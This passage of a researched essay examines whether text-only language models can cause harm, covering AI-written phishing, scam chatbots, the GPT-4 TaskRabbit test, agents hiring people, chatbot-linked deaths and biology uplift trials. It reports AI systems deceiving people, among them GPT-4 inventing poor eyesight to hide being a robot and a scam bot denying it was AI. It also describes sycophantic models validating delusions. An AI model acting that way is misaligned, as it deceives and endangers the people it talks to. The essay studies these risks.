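The trials have conflicting results on whether AI matches an expert. Heiding and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group, so AI could be more than 25 percentage points better or worse than the expert. Their expert also wrote just one email for the whole group, which was a disadvantage. Czybik and colleagues used weaker models than a criminal could get, and the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment that Heiding worked on, GPT-4's emails got clicks from at most 44% of recipients,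 and experts' emails got clicks from up to 79%.

Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. Only people with some public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people with none. Among the few hundred people who had public information but received a generic email, about 6% clicked. Compared with them, personalisation raised the click rate by about 70%.

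More information about the target did not make the AI's emails better. People with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, about half as often as everyone else, and the researchers found that the models tended to paraphrase a long profile until few of its details survived. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written emails that they knew were fake. Each extra layer of detail, from the name of the employer up to a colleague and a shared project, made the emails more convincing by only 2.4 points out of 100, and a wrong detail could expose an email as fake. Among the workers who said they would not click, more chose to delete the email and fewer chose to report it as the detail increased. If people behave this way at work, security teams will get fewer reports of the more convincing emails.

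All of these trials measured only whether people clicked or what they said they would do. Someone who clicks may still close the page without entering a password.

### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues compared AI with people over a longer deception. They asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with each of two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. One stranger was a university employee whom the team had trained for six hours in scammers' methods. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

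Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the app at the AI's request and four (18%) at the human's. They also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages. One participant asked the AI whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot somebody's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the person accepted the explanation.

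The sample is tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which may account for some of the gap. The human partners were also beginners doing this as part of their jobs, and a scammer with months of practice would probably have done better. A stranger asking for $10,000 would certainly have done worse than one recommending an app. But the trial does show that a model can keep up a false identity for a week with educated people who talk to it every day, which Noah Smith's readers in 2023 might reasonably have doubted.

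The program was more than a text-only chatbot. Ordinary software around the model sent the messages, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the conversation when it lapsed, all of which a worker does in a scam compound.

### Which victims are worth pursuing

Automation matters most for the cost of each attempt. Heiding and colleagues estimated this cost for phishing, and their figures can be used to calculate how much a criminal must take from each victim to break even. They valued the criminal's time at the average American wage, $34.55 an hour. No good figure exists for how often a click leads to a payment, so they used one from marketing, where a typical website turns 2.35% of visitors into customers.

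| | Expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal's time per target | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Other costs per target | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Total cost per target | $17.29 | $0.63 |
| Targets who click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Emails per paying victim | 79 | 79 |
| Takings per victim needed to break even | About $1,360 | About $50 |

Phishing emails written by AI get nearly the same response rate as an expert's, but AI now makes it profitable to target a person with only $300 to lose. Heiding and colleagues used an industry estimate of $136 per victim. At that figure, the expert would earn less than in an ordinary job, while a scammer using AI would earn about $66 an hour more than that job's wage.

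The 30-minute figure assumes that the expert writes a separate email to each target. In the trial, one email went to the whole group of about 25 and did just as well. That works out to 72 seconds per person, and the expert breaks even at about $55. The big saving therefore applies only when the targets have too little in common for one email to suit them all. The result also depends heavily on the share of clicks that lead to a payment, a figure borrowed from marketing. At 0.6%, the lowest rate the researchers considered, an AI campaign would have to take about $190 from each victim to break even, so it would lose money at $136. They also estimated that the system would cost $16,120 to build, which favours gangs with thousands of targets.

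If the chatbot could write but not search, the criminal would still have to gather details about each target himself. Doing this by hand took the researchers 23 of the 34 minutes they needed per target. On the same figures, the criminal's break-even point would fall only from $1,360 to about $1,120. But he can automate the search with ordinary software. The models that Czybik and colleagues used only read and wrote text, while simple scripts fetched the web pages and sent the emails, at a total cost of about 3 cents per target.

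At that price, the AI doesn't have to write as well as an expert. With a click rate of 10%, each click costs 30 cents. The researcher who wrote by hand got more than twice as many clicks per email, but at the American wage each click would have cost nearly $17.

This isn't yet true of the long scams. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked workers still cost less than a model's output. They hadn't heard of any gang that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

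### How much money people lose, and how much of it is due to AI

People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The report counted complaints involving AI for the first time. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. Most of that, $632 million, was lost to fake investments, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Losses to all investment fraud, with or without AI, were $8.6 billion.

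The 4% is partly guesswork, and the FBI has said it may be too low. Victims can report that AI was involved only if they noticed it, and a well-written message gives no sign of whether a person or an AI wrote it. The figure also covers all kinds of AI, not only text.

A much higher estimate is just as easy to defend. People reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI attributes largely to organised gangs in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If most of those gangs work like the ones Gressel and colleagues studied, a chatbot probably polished or translated messages in a large share of these cases. But nobody has measured the losses that would not have happened without AI, and they could be far smaller than either figure because the gangs were stealing billions before they had chatbots.

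The trend in reported losses doesn't settle whether language models have increased fraud. Losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out, and by between 21% and 33% in each of the next three years. In dollars, though, the two largest increases were in 2024 and 2025. Complaints about phishing fell from about 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while the models were getting much better at writing phishing messages. There may have been less phishing, or people may have recognised less of it.

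An AI company can see what criminals type into its products, but little of what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised to young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist replied to men who responded and sent them to Telegram, where human workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It relied mainly on the scammers' own messages, which suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify them.

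The same report covers scammers who posed as lawyers and the FBI's complaints centre and offered to recover fraud victims' money. They used ChatGPT most often to translate, but also to write as American attorneys and to forge a bar association card. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), about another Cambodian network, also says the total losses are unknown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes a network of fraudulent dating apps, warns that its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical ones. Such reports show that criminals find chatbots useful, but they can't be used to estimate how much fraud chatbots cause.

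### What limits fraud

Defenders of the text-only argument can reply that writing was never the hard part of fraud. The gangs already had working scripts and cheap labour to type them. OpenAI found in 2025 that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. It also considers how a scam reaches people, such as through targeted advertisements, important to the scam's success regardless of how much AI is used.

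Collecting the money is harder to automate. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which victims can seldom get back, and gangs need people to launder it. In some scams a courier goes to the victim's home to collect cash or gold, which a chatbot cannot do. The FBI received only about 725 such complaints, but the average loss was about $430,000. Banks and police can also intervene after the victim has been deceived. The FBI credits one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

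These limits reduce what each attempt earns, but cheap attempts still have an advantage. If a bank stops nine transfers in ten, the AI's break-even point rises from $50 to $500, which is still lower than the expert's break-even point when no transfers are stopped.

Filters that judge an email by its wording don't help much. Czybik and colleagues had arranged for the university's filter to let their emails through, but when they later tested it on 3,949 of them, it flagged only one. Filters work better when they look for things that criminals reuse, such as sender names and web domains. Chatbot refusals have a similar weakness. Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues openly asked for a phishing email, but an invitation to a fake research project can be identical to an invitation to a real one. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three companies'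 moderation tools, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them, because the messages were friendly.

AI can also help detect phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how suspicious each email was. It caught 97% of 363 phishing emails, including all nine written by human experts, and raised no false alarms. But the tests included only 18 genuine emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. At that rate, a clerk who receives 60 genuine emails a day would get nine false warnings daily and would soon start ignoring the warnings.

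People can also ask a chatbot whether a message is a scam. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The estimate doesn't measure money saved or lost, and a scammer may send one answer to hundreds of people. People are also unlikely to ask about messages from a supposed fiancé they have been writing to for two months.

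## People who act on what a system tells them

A text-only system can act in the world through people who mean no harm, unlike a fraudster who pastes a chatbot's message into an email knowing what it is for. A freelancer may do a small job for money without asking who wants it done, and a user may act on messages a chatbot has been sending him for weeks.

### What GPT-4 did on TaskRabbit

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one test, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) was one of many retellings.

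The transcript in Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the human testers contributed.

| Stage | The researchers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Told it to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee | Wrote the advertisement and offered $20 |
| The means | Gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it | Chose a worker and sent the details for the new account |
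| The browser | Typed, clicked and took screenshots on its instructions, and were lenient when these were unclear | Wrote the instructions |
| A CAPTCHA on the login page | Replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs | Sent the worker a screenshot to solve |
| The worker's question | Sent the reply it wrote | Reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and made up the excuse |

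The worker solved two CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the second CAPTCHA had expired by the time it went back to the login page. The researcher ended the test, and GPT-4 never got into the account.

The researchers came up with the idea of having GPT-4 hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA, and of having it go back to the worker for help. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, instead says that the model "thought up" a way to get a human to solve it. Before the researchers' hint, GPT-4 had proposed passing the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have seen it either. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, by thinkingaides, also points out that the centre supplied the money. GPT-4 does seem to have come up with the excuse itself. Nothing in the published text told it to deny being a machine,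 although the centre redacted parts of the prompt, and the false name had already presented it as a person.

The test is poor evidence that a model of that generation would have devised such a scheme, but it is better evidence about the people involved. The researcher had agreed in advance to carry out whatever GPT-4 wrote, and so filtered almost nothing. The worker became suspicious, asked the right question and accepted a short answer that was impossible to check. An honest answer might not have changed much, since opening an account for $20 looks like a harmless job whoever is paying.

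### Agents that hire people

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through a website called RentAHuman. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes how two young programmers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched the site for agents to pay people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. An agent can post a job through a direct software connection, and people can also post jobs by hand.

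Many people wanted the work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the site's public listings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. The 303 listings had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each, and the median pay was $25. There is much less evidence that the work was done. Only 37 listings were labelled "completed", and 35 of those had no worker on record. Requesters could apparently close a listing even if nobody had done the job. Through nine partly filled listings, requesters had taken on 194 workers, mostly to follow or promote social media accounts.

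One of the two researchers applied for such a job, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid. A journalist who described a similar experience in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that 30 people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel, but the job remained undone.

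It is also unclear how many of the employers were machines. Software had posted 99 of the 303 listings, but a person can use the same connection to post jobs in bulk. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings on 31 May, by which time requesters had cancelled 531 of them. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and these used only 20 display names. Three quarters of the 72 required someone to act in the physical world, compared with 45% of the listings labelled human, and 30 of the 72 were research fieldwork. Two rival sites had one listing between them. YeckehZaare studied only the advertisements, so the figures don't show how many jobs people finished.

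RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions live use for collecting data and for an "AI-managed laundromat", which it calls an operational experiment. Anthropic has published more detail about a small shop that it let Claude run in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, restocked the shelves when Claude asked. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, let customers talk it into discounts and told them to pay into an account that did not exist. At one point it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. Newer models later ran the shop mostly at a profit, though Claude offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

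So agents can find people willing to work for them but have not yet achieved much this way. The main obstacles have been bad management, unpaid bills and a shortage of real jobs. Workers' refusals have hardly been an obstacle, although premise 3 of the text-only argument relies on people refusing. Some listings deserved refusal. Mehta and Deshkumar found jobs that involved opening accounts under false pretences, impersonating people and getting round security checks. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings with one false alarm, but the site was not using such rules.

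A worker who sees only one step of a plan often has no reason to refuse that step. Even if the job looks suspicious, an employer can ask somebody else. If each person has a 90% chance of turning the job down and 29 people decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. A text-only system could not post the job itself, but it needs only one person willing to post it, as the researcher did for GPT-4.

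### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, acted on behalf of a chatbot without being paid to do so. His work included testing the chatbot, an unreleased system called LaMDA, for hateful and discriminatory language. After months of conversation he came to believe that it was sentient and had rights. By his own account, LaMDA asked for a lawyer, so he invited one to his home to talk to it. He also contacted a congressional committee about Google's conduct, spoke to *The Washington Post* and published an edited conversation with LaMDA. Google put him on paid leave in June 2022 and dismissed him in July, saying that his claims were wholly unfounded and that he had broken its confidentiality rules.

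LaMDA does not appear to have had a plan. Early in the published conversation, Lemoine said he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA's reply was an enthusiastic yes. A program that continues dialogues will often produce replies that accept such a premise, and on Shanahan and colleagues' account of such systems, LaMDA was playing the character that Lemoine's question had suggested. Lemoine then acted in the world in ways that LaMDA could not, and was considerably worse off for it.

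Google replied that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had reached the same conclusion. This is a fair defence of premise 3, since almost every reader had judged the text soundly and the one exception achieved nothing for LaMDA. But Google had shown LaMDA only to its staff and a few others. Although one man is too few to estimate a rate from, a chatbot with 800 million users would have 800,000 such advocates if one user in a thousand reacted as he did.

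### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a milder but much larger reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some preferred GPT-4o for writing or other work, and others regarded it as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. In February 2026 it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again, despite petitions. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

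A campaign to save a product doesn't prove that anything sinister has happened. Customers got Coca-Cola to bring back its old recipe in 1985. But unlike a drink, a chatbot can discuss its own removal with the people who like it, and can adapt to each of them. Training on users' ratings also rewards whatever people enjoy reading. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. This kind of training can give a model loyal defenders even if the model has no wish to survive, and those defenders can influence what the company does with it.

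GPT-4o is also the model at issue in most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT. The coordinated cases in California arise from it, according to *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* by Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs.

### Deaths, delusions and the courts

Families have sued over suicides and killings that followed long conversations with chatbots. Their complaints quote the conversations selectively, using the most damaging passages. No court appears to have decided after a trial that a chatbot caused a death.

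Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case in October 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14. He had been using Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. The company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech and that product liability law does not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas", as quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward in May 2025. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit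 linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the two companies also agreed in principle to settle with other families. The settlements do not establish whether the chatbot caused the harm.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises their claim that ChatGPT gave him advice about suicide and offered to help him write a note. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI later denied causing his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of what ChatGPT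 said could be true, because a system that usually responds well may still sometimes give a terrible reply.

*November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) lists seven more suits filed that month. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court brought twelve cases together in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 cases by December. In these cases, OpenAI argues, as Character.AI did, that its chatbot is a service. If the court treats it as a product, the families can win by showing that a design defect caused the harm, but if the court treats it as a service, they would generally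 have to show that OpenAI was careless.

San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) include that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whose story *The New York Times* reported in 2025. Over three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, Brooks came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. ChatGPT encouraged him to warn the authorities, and he wrote to security agencies in Canada and the United States. He had asked it dozens of times whether the idea was real, as premise 3 requires, but ChatGPT was the source he needed to check. He gave up the belief after Gemini, another company's chatbot, told him the theory was almost certainly false.

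In other cases, the person harmed had never read the text. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the claim that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her side of the family is suing OpenAI in state court, and his estate is suing in federal court. OpenAI argued that the two cases were too similar to run at once, but a judge let the federal case proceed in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

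A widow has sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a third case, a woman said that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over the logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it heard of the matter, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. Premise 3 does not help these victims, because the reader who could have refused was the person threatening them.

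State governments have taken a different approach. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They can therefore win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Oregon sued in November and is asking for at least $2 billion (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

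### From a small percentage to a number of people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
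| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding the rows could count some people more than once. The estimates also depend on software that looks for rare events. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In some, users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted.

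None of these figures measures how many people chatbots have made ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, 2.7 million of them would have it, nearly five times the number OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania in a week. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or about 14,000 a week. A tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT, so about 1,400 of its users would die by suicide each week even if it had no effect on anyone. Sam Altman made a similar estimate of 1,500 in a September 2025 interview, which led him to wonder whether ChatGPT could have done more to help them.

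A person's mental state can also lead them to use a chatbot heavily. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, has grand ideas and wants to talk about them at four in the morning, when only a chatbot will answer. The transcript will then show delusions and use growing together whether or not the chatbot made anything worse. People who are already lonely or desperate may also seek out a chatbot because it will answer, and talking to it may help some of them.

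Some chatbot users would develop psychosis anyway, which can explain reported cases but also makes any extra cases hard to detect. About 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, which would be 216,000 among 800 million people. If chatbots raised that figure by 2%, they would cause more than 4,000 extra cases a year. No clinic would notice the increase, and each extra case would look like the ones that would have occurred anyway.

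### What studies can show about cause

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm through a survey. Researchers judged that 102 of them involved delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the false beliefs in 50 of those. About a third of all the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 6% mentioned earlier psychosis. This is some evidence against the view that chatbots affect only people who were already ill. But people chose to report these cases because they blamed a chatbot, and families often recognise early symptoms only in hindsight, so the survey can't establish how common such harm is or what caused it.

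A trial of whether chatbots cause psychosis would have to assign people at random to use a chatbot or not, then track new cases. With 10,000 people in each group, researchers could expect about three new cases in a year among those without a chatbot. If chatbots doubled the risk, there would be about five in the other group, and chance alone often produces a gap that size. Nobody appears to have run such a trial. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots, which can show that a model reinforces a false belief but not that anyone falls ill as a result.

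Trials have therefore measured more common outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two from 2025. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers randomised the type of conversation, not how much people used it, so the loneliness may have come first. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, some people talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day over three weeks while others played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives. However, they used it far less than Brooks did in his three weeks, and neither trial could detect an effect confined to a few vulnerable people.

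An experiment on ordinary quarrels gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that took their side in a personal conflict or to one that did not. People whose chatbot agreed with them became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions, not later behaviour, and a grudge is very different from a delusion. Still, people's preference for the chatbot that sided with them counts against premise 3, which relies on readers to reject bad advice.

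Many young people now ask AI for advice of this kind. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show which came first. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most have someone who could tell them the chatbot is wrong, if they mention what it said.

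### Harm without a plan

Saba argued that an entity can be dangerous only if it has harm as a goal and a plan for reaching it. If even some of the allegations are true, a chatbot can contribute to a death by agreeing with a frightened man about his mother, even if its only goal is to produce a reply that fits the conversation. Premise 2, that text does nothing until a person acts on it, is still true in these cases. But it is reassuring only if that person judges the text independently, and someone who has spent weeks adopting a chatbot's view of his life no longer does.

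Scale matters more than the typical user's good sense. Suppose a chatbot responds well 99.9% of the time to people who may be planning suicide. If 1.2 million such people each have one conversation in a week, 1,200 of them get a bad response. A human counsellor with the same error rate who saw 20 people a week would make about one such mistake a year, and colleagues might catch it.

Noah Smith expected human organisations to notice a chatbot that gave dangerous advice and be on their guard. Grieving families, reporters and eventually attorneys general did notice, but only after people had died. A company that accepts there is a problem can also correct every conversation at once, which no counselling service can do with its staff. OpenAI said in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. An 80% cut would reduce the 1,200 bad responses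 a week to 240.

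## Expert instructions and new knowledge

When someone uses a chatbot's text to do harm, defenders of the text-only argument can still rely on premise 4, that the text contains only what is already public. Noah Smith did so when he compared a chatbot that teaches terrorists to a literature search. Biologists have since tested whether people do better with a chatbot than with a search engine. The best evidence on whether a model can produce something both new and correct comes from mathematics and cryptography.

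### How to measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI's help than with other sources alone. To measure it, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, divide them at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group may use the AI and the internet, while the other may use only the internet, without the AI summaries that search engines now show. Ideally, whoever marks the results doesn't know which group a participant was in. Because the internet-only group can use anything a search finds, a trial like this tests premise 4 directly.

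Researchers often report uplift as a ratio. If 20% of people succeed with the internet and 30% with the AI, the uplift is 1.5. The ratio leaves out the starting rate, so a rise from 1% to 4% gives the same uplift as a rise from 20% to 80%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that trials don't always find.

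People also differ in how well they use chatbots. In a study of 527 teams described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the organisers tried to give each group a similar mix of beginners and experienced users.

### Tests on paper

The early trials were planning exercises, in which people wrote out how they would carry out a dangerous biological project and experts scored their answers. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

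Later models helped more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, in Anthropic's trials, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. They also warn that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants, so one able person could change the result. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone, but nobody produced a plan the markers considered fully workable.

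Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions from eight biology sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts.

These results are less impressive than they sound. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and short written tests, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone also often did better than the novices they were helping. A novice who pasted each question into a model and copied its answer might therefore have scored higher than one who thought about it, so the tests measured the models' knowledge more than anything the novices had learned.

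One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions that virologists wrote about problems in laboratory work, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the questions require images, and experts scored 21.1% on the rest. The score is low partly because each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they identify every true one. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get about 24% of such questions right.

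OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The virologists could use any source except AI and colleagues, so they had search engines, which are just as good as AI according to premise 4. The pieces of each answer may well have been published somewhere, but experts who knew where to look usually couldn't put them together in half an hour.

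### A trial in a real laboratory

A person can answer questions about laboratory work and still be unable to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that tested whether AI helps with the work itself. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They were given 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They got safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use.

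Half of the participants had only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added as they came out. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before the researchers assigned the groups.

| | With AI | Internet only |
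|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI made no detectable difference to how many people finished the core tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a substantial one, but not the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues had found on paper.

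Some results suggested that AI helped. People with AI grew their cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. But the people who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them least. By the end, participants with AI thought it was less useful than they had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped them.

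### Tacit skill and bad advice

One explanation for the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory is tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. A beginner can read that bread dough should become elastic, but has to feel it to know when to stop kneading. Laboratory work requires many such judgements, which a chatbot's written instructions may not convey. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful source, probably because videos show what people do with their hands.

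Biologists disagree about how much protection this provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence. They say people use “tacit knowledge” to describe skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but may need years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They also point out that about 7,500 students, including some still at school, compete each year to engineer biological systems.

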